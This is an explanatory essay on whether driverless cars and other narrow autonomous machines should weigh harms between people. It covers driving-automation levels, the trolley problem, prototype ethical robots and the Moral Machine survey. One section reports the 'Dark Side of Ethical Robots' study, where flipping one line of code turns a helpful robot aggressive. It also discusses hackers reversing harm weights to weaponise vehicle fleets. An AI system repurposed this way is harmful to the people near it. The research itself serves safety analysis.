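# Should self-driving cars and other narrow autonomous machines make ethical tradeoffs?

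## The machines, the question and the main answers

Driverless taxis, delivery drones and hospital robots each do one kind of job in the physical world and can hurt someone while doing it. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether the software in these machines should ever weigh harm to one person against harm to another and, if so, who should set the weights. Most of the debate is about cars. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require an automated vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human, but that standard does not settle what the vehicle should do when every available action would hurt someone.

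### One blocked lane, three designs

Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying one passenger down a city street at 50 km/h when a stack of steel pipes slides off a parked lorry and fills the lane 15 metres ahead. A cyclist is coming the other way, a pedestrian is standing on the pavement, and a motorcyclist is following too closely. If the taxi takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road, it still hits the pipes at about 23 km/h.

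In one possible design, the software estimates who might be hurt on each path the taxi could take, how likely that is and how severe the injury would be. It then picks the path with the lowest total expected harm. Swerving left would spare the passenger a jolt and perhaps an injury, but it might kill the cyclist. To compare the two, the software needs a number for how much the passenger's injury counts relative to the cyclist's death.

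In another design, the car responds to an emergency by braking as hard as the tyres allow and staying in its lane until it stops. Engineers chose this response in advance, and the software does not compare the possible harms to the people nearby.

A third design brings in a person. The taxi might issue a takeover request, a signal for someone in the vehicle to resume driving within a set time. Or it might request remote assistance, which is advice or permission from a person elsewhere who does not steer the vehicle directly. Without braking, the taxi would reach the pipes in 1.1 seconds, too soon for anyone to help with the collision itself. A person can help afterwards, when the taxi has stopped in front of the pipes and the only way round them is the oncoming lane.

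The taxi is a narrow autonomous system, meaning a machine that acts in the physical world without moment-to-moment human control, but only within one kind of task. Often the limits are tighter. EU approval rules, published in the legal database EUR-Lex, list three uses for fully automated vehicles: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, running a fixed route between two points, and parking in a predefined facility.

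An ethical tradeoff is a choice that lowers harm or risk for some people but raises it for others, or sacrifices something else of moral value, such as privacy. The braking design makes one too, since a hard stop protects the cyclist and the pedestrian but puts the motorcyclist behind at risk. A crash dilemma is the extreme case, in which every available manoeuvre harms someone and different manoeuvres harm different people. The harm-comparing design differs because it contains an explicit ethical procedure, a part of the software that represents moral considerations as such and uses them to choose between actions.

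### How an automated vehicle drives

The software does four jobs, many times a second. The first is sensing. The software uses data from cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to work out what is around the car, where each object is and how fast it is moving. The results are estimates, and the taxi's sensors may not distinguish steel pipes from cardboard tubes. The second job is to predict what those objects will do. The cyclist will probably carry straight on, but might brake or wobble towards the kerb.

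Then the trajectory planner compares possible paths and speeds over the next few seconds and picks one. In many designs it does so with a cost function, a formula that gives each path a score. A bare version might read:

cost of a path = *w*₁ × collision risk + *w*₂ × traffic rules broken + *w*₃ × discomfort + *w*₄ × delay

The planner chooses the path with the lowest weighted total. The weights (*w*₁ and so on) set how much each consideration counts relative to the others, so raising *w*₁ gives wider gaps and longer journeys. Engineers can also split the collision term by person, with separate weights for passenger, cyclist and pedestrian. They are then setting the risk distribution, which is how the probability and severity of harm are divided among the people a manoeuvre affects. The last job, control, turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration.

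Some developers train one neural network to do several of these jobs, in which case there may be no list of weights for an outsider to read.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide to the new UN rules by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, includes perception, decision-making, planning and control in the driving task but excludes the choice of destination and route. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, with no human driving while the system is active.

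The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5. SAE International's newer edition (2026) keeps this scale.

| Level | What the feature does | Who deals with its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Gives warnings and momentary help | The driver, who drives throughout |
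| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | The driver, who supervises throughout |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who supervises throughout |
| 3, conditional | Performs the whole driving task in limited conditions | A person in the vehicle, on request |
| 4, high | Performs the whole driving task in limited conditions | The system itself |
| 5, full | Performs the whole driving task wherever a human could drive | The system itself |

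The important break is between Levels 2 and 3, and features for driving in traffic jams exist at both levels. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *LEVELS OF AUTOMATION*, a trade association's guide, describes a Level 2 traffic-jam assistant that steers and keeps its distance on a motorway while the driver watches the road. ISO/SAE International describes a Level 3 traffic-jam feature that does all the driving until the jam clears, then needs a human to take over. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can change levels during a trip. It also depends on the role the designers gave the human, not what that person is actually doing, so someone who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver.

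From Level 3 upwards, the automated driving system's task includes avoiding a crash or making it less severe. The taxi's software therefore has to respond to the pipes in the road, whereas in a Level 2 car the driver would have to.

Everything below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which its makers designed it. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of a draft of the UN rules, a manufacturer must describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet. The taxi's ODD might be certain districts of one city, in any light but not in snow.

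The fallback is what happens when the system fails or leaves its ODD. At Level 3, a person takes over. Under the ISO/SAE International standard, the car may stop in its lane if that person does not respond. At Level 4, the system itself brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The standard lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms, but philosophers and journalists still use them.

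### What the trolley problem was for

Debates about driverless cars borrow heavily from the trolley problem, usually in a shortened form. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the problem while writing about abortion, in the year the UK legalised it. Edmonds (2025) recounts in *Thought experiment 10* that one of her questions was whether doctors might take the life of a foetus as a side effect of saving the mother.

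In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) tests the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes knowingly cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. She compares two cases. In the first, a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. Foot asks why we think the driver should steer towards the one man but are appalled at the idea of the judge framing the innocent man, when both choices trade one life for five.

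Under the doctrine, the cases differ because the driver foresees a death but doesn't need it, while the judge's plan fails unless the innocent man dies. If the man on the track clings to the tunnel wall and survives, the driver's plan still succeeds. Foot once found this explanation conclusive but came to prefer one based on duties. Negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, are generally stricter than positive duties, which are duties to help them. The driver will injure someone on either track, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring someone in order to help others, which is much harder to justify.

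In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem and made it harder. She replaced Foot's judge with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for his organs. She restated Foot's solution as two claims, that killing one is worse than letting five die and that killing five is worse than killing one. She then imagined that the driver has fainted and a bystander is standing next to a switch. Turning the trolley would kill one person, while doing nothing would only let five die, so on Foot's account the bystander may not turn it. Thomson thought the bystander may, and the problem she named is to explain why, given that the surgeon may not operate.

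One possible explanation for the difference is that the surgeon uses his victim. He could not save his five patients without the visitor, whereas the bystander could save the five on the track even if the side track were empty. Thomson doubted that this was enough. She imagined that the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the one man stops the trolley. The bystander now needs him too, but Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made so great a moral difference. She later changed her mind and denied that the bystander may turn the trolley at all, as Lillehammer recounts in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*.

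Lillehammer also points out that, as philosophers standardly understand it, the trolley problem only arises from comparing two cases in which the harms are equal but the verdicts differ. The version borrowed for self-driving cars, with one vehicle and two groups of potential victims, is only one of these cases, and Foot thought nobody would hesitate over it. The Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a driverless car should spare, is based on that same case. Foot also wrote that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die. She deliberately set that uncertainty aside to isolate a principle, but the software that plans a self-driving car's path has to account for it.

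### Four kinds of ethical agent

When people in this debate ask what kind of ethical agent a car should be, they most often use the distinctions that the philosopher James Moor sets out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. Moor's examples are cockpit devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground or another aircraft, and cash machines that check the balance and cap daily withdrawals. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents do this too, and also have consciousness,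 intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Every car on the road is an ethical impact agent, and nobody in the debate proposes building a full ethical agent. The dispute is over the two kinds in between. The taxi that brakes and stops is an implicit agent, and the taxi that compares harms is at least a candidate for an explicit one. The border between the two is not sharp. If an engineer gives collisions with pedestrians a high weight in the cost function, that weight reflects a moral judgement, but the software holds it only as a number and treats it like the weight for a bumpy ride. Whether that makes the car an explicit agent depends on how strictly one defines "ethical information".

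Moor wanted explicit agents, and wrote that stopping at implicit ones is "to be content with too little". He thought the most serious objection was that computers lack common sense, but replied that a robot without it might still do well enough in a limited set of situations, which is where a narrow machine works. He also thought people might have good reason not to let a robot make a decision, even one it would make well. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether the four categories are still useful to regulators now that the EU has an AI Act.

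### Four answers

Four positions cover most of the debate, and some of them combine easily.

The first answer is that machines need explicit procedures for choosing between harms, because some situations leave only harmful options and designers cannot foresee them all.

Others hold that a narrow machine doesn't need to reason about ethics if it keeps out of danger, stops when in doubt and leaves the remaining choices to a person.

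Others argue that tradeoffs are unavoidable because any planning software distributes risk among people, whatever its makers call it. They think designers and lawmakers, who can be held accountable for the result, should decide openly how to distribute that risk before the vehicle reaches the road. They disagree with advocates of explicit procedures mainly about who should exercise moral judgement and when.

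The last position is that the question distracts from ordinary safety. Crash dilemmas are rare, and effort spent on them would save more lives if it went into better sensing, better brakes and lower speeds. A car doing 40 km/h with the braking assumed for the taxi would have stopped in about 12 metres, three metres short of the pipes.

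## How an explicit ethical decision procedure works

Published designs for explicit ethical procedures differ a good deal, but most follow the same five steps. The software lists the actions open to the machine, predicts the outcomes of each, describes those outcomes in moral terms, scores the actions or rules some out, and then acts.

In the example of the taxi and the fallen steel pipes, suppose the software lists four actions and estimates the chance that each will seriously injure somebody. The figures are made up.

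| Action | Passenger | Person outside the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard, stay in lane | 12% | Motorcyclist behind, 6% |
| Brake gently, stay in lane | 20% | Motorcyclist behind, 1% |
| Swerve left | 1% | Oncoming cyclist, 9% |
| Swerve right, on to the pavement | 3% | Pedestrian, 4% |

### What each step needs

The software can't choose an action that isn't on its list. A designer might leave out gentle braking, since it looks like a strange response to an emergency. If the rule puts people outside the taxi first, the taxi would then mount the pavement, because the pedestrian's 4% is the lowest figure left in the last column. With gentle braking on the list, it stays in its lane. Longer lists take more computing time, however, and the taxi has about a second to choose.

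To predict outcomes, the software needs the position and speed of everyone nearby, a model of how the taxi moves, and an assumption about what other people will do next. Small errors matter when the options are close. Counting both people, swerving right causes 7 serious injuries per hundred incidents and swerving left causes 10. If the pedestrian's true risk is 8% rather than 4%, swerving left becomes the safer option. Engineers would need records of many similar incidents to distinguish 4% from 8%, and such incidents are rare.

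Prediction yields positions, speeds and impacts, but someone still has to decide which of these count as harms and how serious each one is. The table counts only serious injuries. It leaves out that the passenger chose to get into the taxi, that pedestrians have a stronger claim to the pavement than cars do, and that a cyclist hit head-on is more likely to die than a passenger wearing a seat belt. Later steps can't take account of anything left out at this step. The software may also lack data it needs here, such as which shapes on the pavement are people and how badly a given impact would hurt them.

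To score its options, the machine needs a ranking of harms or a rule for how much of one harm equals another, which sensors can't supply. It then acts, but because planning software recalculates many times a second, it may pick a different action each time. If two options score almost equally, a small change in the sensor data could change the choice halfway through a swerve.

### Four ways to choose

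The simplest design is a veto, a hard rule that forbids a class of actions whatever they would achieve. The rule "Never steer into a space where there is a person" excludes both swerves. It doesn't rank the two kinds of braking, so the ordinary planner chooses between them, and a planner designed to lower the impact speed will brake hard. Vetoes are easy to inspect but crude. A stricter rule against any risk of serious injury to people outside the taxi would exclude all four actions, so the designers would need a default.

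In a ranked design, a lower rule matters only when actions tie on the higher one. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield wrote such a program for *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). It takes the types of actor in order of precedence, keeps only the actions with the least severe outcomes for the first type, then compares those actions by their outcomes for the next. If people outside the taxi come first, the taxi brakes gently, and the passenger's 20% risk is never considered because no other action ties at 1%. If the passenger comes first, the taxi swerves towards the cyclist. Dennis and colleagues used coarse outcomes, such as "collision" and "fell in the hole", so ties were common. If risks were estimated to the nearest percentage point, ties would be rare and the lower rules would hardly ever matter.

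A weighted sum adds up the harms. If the designers count an injury to someone outside the taxi as *w* times as bad as an injury to the passenger, each action costs:

passenger's risk + *w* × outsider's risk

With *w* = 1 the totals are 18, 21, 10 and 7, and the taxi mounts the pavement. Gentle braking has the lowest total once 20 + *w* is less than 3 + 4*w*, or when *w* is above about 5.7. A designer who sets *w* at 6 therefore gets the same answer as one who ranks outsiders first. Dennis and colleagues likewise point out that suitable weights can reproduce vetoes. The format of the rule therefore matters less than it seems to. The moral disagreement is mostly over the numbers, and somebody has to be able to justify setting *w* at 6 rather than 5.

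The remaining design avoids that question by learning from people. Engineers show raters pairs of actions, ask which is more ethical, and fit a function that reproduces their answers. The taxi's choice then depends on who the raters are. People who dislike seeing a car leave the road might teach it to brake hard, while people who picture themselves in the back seat might teach it to swerve left. The weights are hard to read from the fitted function, though nobody has to state them in advance.

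Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* (2009) set many of the terms for this field, call an approach "top-down" when programmers code a moral theory directly and "bottom-up" when software generalises from examples. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* reports that Wallach and Allen thought a hybrid of the two was the most promising. Many prototypes weigh outcomes. One practical reason, according to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, is that a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue.

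### The robot with a consequence engine

The best-known physical test, described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), used robots small enough to hold in one hand. The paper starts from a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole. The robot can go left, straight on or right, or stand still. A "consequence engine" simulates each action and rates the danger to the robot and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

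| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The rule puts the person's safety before the robot's. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it goes right and bumps into the person at low speed, because that has a danger score of 4 for the person rather than 10.

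For the experiment, another robot played the person, and the hole was a virtual square 60 cm across. Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible actions, looking ten seconds ahead. According to an article on the robotics website Robohub, the engine blocks actions with bad simulated outcomes and leaves the robot's ordinary controller to choose among the rest. When alone, the robot avoided the hole every time. When the stand-in headed for the hole, the robot cut across its path every time, triggering the stand-in's collision avoidance, which turned it away.

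The researchers made the sensing easy by using an overhead tracking system to supply everyone's position and by telling the robot where the hole was. The simulation assumed that the stand-in would continue in a straight line. This was nearly true, and new predictions every half second corrected the small errors. The movements of a cyclist or a child are much harder to predict.

Then they added a second stand-in, the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that in 33 runs the robot saved both stand-ins 3 times, one of them 16 times and neither 14 times. There was clearly time to save one, but in the failed runs the robot would set off towards one stand-in, turn round when the engine's next pass favoured the other, and reach neither in time. Winfield called this dithering. The successes came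 from small random differences in the robots' positions or starting times, which let the engine detect one danger first.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a tie-break but left it out because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose it. That seems right about whom to save, but it doesn't explain the 14 failures. A rule to finish whichever rescue the robot had begun, or a coin toss, would probably have prevented most of them. Neither requires a view about whose life matters more, though a coin toss commits the designer to giving each person an equal chance. A taxi with the same fault could abandon one swerve for another and hit someone whom either manoeuvre would have missed.

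Philosophers have drawn opposite lessons from the experiment. Miller and colleagues, cited by Formosa and Ryan, concluded that the robot needed more capability rather than more ethics. Formosa and Ryan reply that even a faster robot would sometimes face two people and have time to help only one.

Testing can only sample what such a robot might do, so Dennis and colleagues tried to prove how it would behave. They rebuilt the scenario on a five-by-five grid and used a model checker, a program that works through every possible run. They proved that if the robot's software registered that a person was in danger and that there was a clear path to them, that person never fell in. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The proof covers the choice the robot makes given its information, but much of the danger with a road vehicle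 is that this information may be wrong or incomplete.

### Turning the robot against people

Predicting what will hurt someone is as useful for hurting them as for protecting them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two humanoid robots playing a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides the ball. One robot stood in for a human player and had to walk to one of two buttons without being told which was correct. The other robot was an assistant whose software contained the answer.

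About once a second, the assistant's software compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing at either button. For each action, it predicted where the player and the assistant would end up. It then scored the desirability of each predicted position from 0 to 1, based on its distance from the wrong button. Standing on the wrong button scored about 0.08, and standing half a metre away scored about 0.92.

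One line of code turned those two scores into a decision:

- ethical robot: value of an action = player's score
- competitive robot: value of an action = assistant's own score
- aggressive robot: value of an action = minus the player's score

The ethical version waved its arms to redirect the player whenever they headed for the wrong button. The competitive version walked to the winning button and ignored the player's choice. The aggressive version pointed players who were heading for the right button towards the wrong one, though it gained nothing by doing so. All three versions used the same software for listing and predicting.

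In 2016, Winfield thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. By 2018, partly because of this result, he had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into driverless cars at all. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he worries that manufacturers could exploit their customers, that owners or technicians could alter the ethics settings, and most of all that hackers could take over a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would help, as would disabling the ethical rules when a check against a secure server fails, but he doubts that either would stop a determined attacker with stolen keys.

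Winfield accepts that hackers can attack any driverless car, but thinks explicit ethical rules make it much easier to turn one into a weapon, because a few lines of code then determine its behaviour. The difference may be smaller for cars than for his robots, because an ordinary trajectory planner that weighs collision risk also predicts impacts, and an attacker could reverse the sign of that weight. If so, the danger comes from any software that scores actions by the harm they would do to people, whether or not its makers call it ethical.

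### The Ethical Decision Head

A more recent prototype applies learned preferences to cars. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network that would take over from a vehicle's ordinary software when braking could no longer prevent a collision. The network can keep going, swerve left or swerve right. It also has outputs for braking and accelerating, but the researchers disabled them.

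The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios according to a rulebook, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians are in each of three directions. The rulebook gives each scenario two correct answers. The "utilitarian" answer is the direction with the fewest pedestrian casualties, and the "Kantian" answer is always to keep going.

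Separately, two college-age raters with no training in ethical theory compared pairs of trajectories and said which was more ethically appropriate. The researchers used their answers to train a reward model, which gives each action a score. The predicted chance that a rater prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is σ(A's score − B's score), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when the scores are equal. The researchers then trained the driving network by trial and error, using a reward that was 70% this learned score and 30% fixed safety terms.

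The network learned the Kantian answer perfectly, but as Mbrice and colleagues say, this shows only that the training software works, since the answer never changes. On the utilitarian task, the network trained with human feedback matched the rulebook in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). It never swerved left, although left was the correct answer in half of the full set of scenarios. A network that always swerved left would have done better. When the researchers replaced the human feedback with direct rewards, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

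Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice and inaction to redirecting harm, and that the network learned this preference accurately. The evidence for this is weak. The utilitarian answers count only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passenger to spare more people on the road would have matched those answers. A dislike of redirecting harm could explain why the network kept going so often, but not why it would swerve right and never left. The researchers' plots show the learned reward levelling off while performance on the true objective kept falling, which they describe as overfitting to noise in the raters' preferences. The study used two raters and published no measure of how far they agreed, so a fault in training is at least as likely to explain the results as a real feature of human morality.

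The 90.3% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the network's input includes the number of pedestrians in each direction. One line of ordinary code that picks the direction with the fewest pedestrians should match the rulebook almost every time.

The Kantian rule, an optional setting that is off by default, penalises every swerve that hits a pedestrian on the grounds that it uses the person as a means. But a swerving car usually doesn't use the people it hits, just as Foot's tram driver doesn't use the man on the side track. The software can't distinguish using a person from merely hitting one because it records that someone was hit but not what role the impact played in the plan.

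The tests involved no driving, even in simulation. The scenarios use the same kinds of data as CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, but the paper's one CARLA picture is an illustration. In each scenario, the network made a single choice and was given the exact number of people in each direction, with no sensor errors or failed swerves. The tests also didn't examine when the network should take over, which would require the car to detect reliably, within a fraction of a second, that braking won't be enough.

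### Moral agents or safe machines?

Software of this kind raises the question of whether anyone should build "artificial moral agents", machines that make ethical judgements and act on them without a person's input at the time. In a passage that Winfield and colleagues quote, Wallach and Allen begin their case for such machines by arguing that people can trust a multipurpose machine operating away from its designers only if it considers possible harms when choosing its actions. They argue that this requirement goes beyond ordinary product safety.

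In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) see no need for artificial moral agents. Many machines can hurt people, and the usual remedy is a safety feature, such as a sensor on a lift door or a guard on a lawnmower, or a limit on where people may use the machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works in morally charged situations, but it only advises the human operator, who makes the decision. They suspect that talk of moral machines encourages people to believe a robot cares about them, and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

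Formosa and Ryan answer that safety is not enough in three kinds of case. First, a robot that only avoids causing harm won't rescue someone from a river. Second, one person's safety can conflict with another's, as in a crash dilemma. Third, safety can conflict with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine and a robot has to weigh the refusal against the patient's health. They think some machines, such as toasters, only need to be safe, but that driverless cars need to be moral agents because an emergency leaves no time to consult a person.

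Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, have built several such systems. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, they argue that ethics is about taking the best action and not just avoiding harm, so a robot looking after a child may be right to push the child over to keep them out of the path of a car. They train their systems on cases where ethicists agree, so that the machine can cite a principle for what it did. Where the ethics is in dispute, they recommend keeping a human in the loop. Their approach is hard to apply to crash dilemmas, because people disagree about the answer and there is no time to ask anyone.

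Formosa and Ryan are right that a choice remains after the engineers have done their best, even between the taxi's two ways of braking, but that doesn't mean the taxi has to exercise moral judgement. Their own example of a simple moral agent is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because that maximises happiness. An engineer could write the same code to comply with a regulation, and the car would behave the same way, because only the engineer's reason for writing it would differ.

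Alejandro Rosas makes this argument in the replies that Poulsen and colleagues collected, even though he thinks moral agents will eventually be necessary. A machine with a limited domain can follow rules of the form "if the facts are *p*, do *x*", and only the programmers need to know the ethical principles behind them. He thinks a machine needs explicit moral reasoning once it can learn about any subject and move freely through the world. He would have cars follow rules designed to comply with the law, even in trolley-type dilemmas. Wallach and Allen's argument from trust is also limited, because it concerns multipurpose machines. In the same collection as Rosas, Winfield noted that the only explicit ethical agents in 2019 were a few laboratory prototypes.

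Other critics think machines can't be moral agents. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man named Adam who has to decide whether doctors should keep treating his comatose father or let him die, in which case the father's organs could save three people. Adam asks an app trained on ethics journals, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks Adam has behaved shallowly, whereas someone who uses an app to work out mortgage payments has not. Anyone could calculate the payments for that person, but a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it, and any remorse will be Adam's, not the app's. Duncan Purves and colleagues, writing mainly about autonomous weapons, argued in 2015 that machines cannot act for the right reasons even when they do the right thing. According to *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*,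 an artificial agent may likewise behave just as a virtuous driver would and still lack the experience that acting for the right reasons requires.

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, points out that such critics often don't make clear what they are rejecting. They might be denying that a machine can be a full moral agent, or that it can even be "functionally moral", which means reliably doing what morality requires without understanding it. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, defends the functional standard for language models, using a driverless public bus as the example. Brophy doesn't require a system to understand its reasons if it behaves reliably, responds to correction and gives reasons people can assess. The drawback is that those reasons may not describe how the system reached its decision.

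The objection about reasons has little force against a taxi judged by the functional standard. An airbag doesn't act for reasons either, and nobody concludes that cars shouldn't have one. Sparrow's example does show that people can't hand responsibility to software. If an engineer sets *w* at 6 and a passenger dies as a result, the engineer and the company made that decision, just as Adam made his.

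The objections that matter most for a narrow machine are more practical. The risk estimates may be too poor to support fine comparisons between people, an attacker may be able to reverse the scores, and training on ratings from a few people may produce behaviour that nobody intended. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins' main remedy is to restrict where the machine operates. This helps with some of these problems, but less on a road than in their example of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. A taxi has one task, as AlphaGo does, but it works in streets where anyone can turn up rather than in a closed world. Robbins has suggested giving driverless cars their own zones, with no human drivers, cyclists or pedestrians. Formosa and Ryan reply that this would leave everyone outside the zones at risk from human drivers, and that even inside a zone a car could break down in front of another.

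## What the Moral Machine study measured

Software that compares harms needs a way to weight them, and several research groups have surveyed the public to find one. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which the journal *Science* published in 2016. Each survey had between 182 and 451 participants. The researchers recruited US residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each.

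In the first survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When asked to rate the most moral way to program a car from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. But approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save a single pedestrian.

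People rated cars that sacrifice their passengers lower when asked about buying one than when asked about morality. In the third survey, respondents imagined riding with a family member, and on average they still rated sacrificing both passengers as more moral than not. But their median likelihood of buying, out of 100, was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both and 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten others got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

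Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each person is tempted not to. Governments often solve such problems by requiring cooperation by law. That might backfire here, because the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. If the law kept people in ordinary cars, and driverless cars were much safer, it could cause more deaths than it prevented.

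That argument relies on what people in 2015 predicted about a product they had never used. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change. The argument also applies less directly to self-driving taxis, whose passengers don't buy the car or choose its software.

The inconsistency is a problem for anyone who wants to learn weights from people. Mbrice and colleagues, who trained a network on two raters' judgements, cite the 2016 result as a reason to use human feedback and regard the inconsistency as a feature of moral reasoning rather than a failure. But a planner that adds up harms can use only one value of *w* (the weight on an injury to someone outside the car) at a time. Its designers would have to decide whether to question people as voters, pedestrians or customers, and the answers would probably differ.

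### The task and the arithmetic

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then joined a larger team that put the question to people online. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website, launched in June 2016, that collected 39.6 million decisions in ten languages. About 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories took part.

Each screen showed a self-driving car about to crash, and the user chose what it should do by clicking on one of two pictures. In one the car stayed on course, and in the other it swerved. Each choice killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. *SimBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well language models imitate human answers, reproduces a typical example in which the car's brakes have suddenly failed. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves into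 a concrete barrier, it kills its passengers, who are a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman.

The site varied nine attributes. Six described the characters: how many there were, and whether they were humans or pets, young or elderly, male or female, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status. The other three described the situation: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. A session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the first six attributes and one generated entirely at random. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a user was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

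To separate the attributes, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a method from survey research that estimates how much each feature of an option affects people's choices. For age, the calculation is:

effect of age = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if elderly)

where P is a probability averaged over all the other attributes. Because the site varied those attributes at random, they should cancel out. The effect of age was 0.49. When a young group faces an elderly one, sparing one means killing the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Users therefore spared the young about 75% of the time and the elderly about 25%.

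A planner could not use an effect of this kind as a weight. An effect of 0.5 could mean that everyone spares the young three times out of four, or that half of people always spare the young and the other half choose at random. It also doesn't measure how many elderly people's lives users would trade for one child's. The effect for pedestrians over passengers was about 0.1, a split of roughly 55 to 45. To turn that into a value of *w* for the taxi, an analyst would need a further model of how people trade lives, and the result would apply to deaths that are certain, not to a 9% risk to a cyclist.

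### What users preferred, and who they were

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Users also tended to spare people crossing legally, people of high status, fit people and women, though most of these preferences were weaker. The two weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course over swerving.

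To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and used a clustering algorithm, which groups together countries with similar sets of nine effects. It produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Where | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Includes separate Scandinavian and Commonwealth groups |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | Much weaker preference for the young and for high status |
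| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women and the fit, weaker preference for humans over pets |

The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and legal over illegal crossers were about equally strong in all three clusters. People in countries with stronger rule of law were less willing to spare those who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. These are correlations between countries, and some national samples were small, with sizes ranging from 101 to 448,125 people.

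The participants were self-selected. Most users who filled in the demographic survey were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. As a check, they reweighted the US answers to match census data on sex, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same except for the preference between passengers and pedestrians. This is unfortunate because that preference is the closest of the nine to the choice of *w*, and a taxi can always detect whether someone is inside it.

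### When people can choose equal treatment

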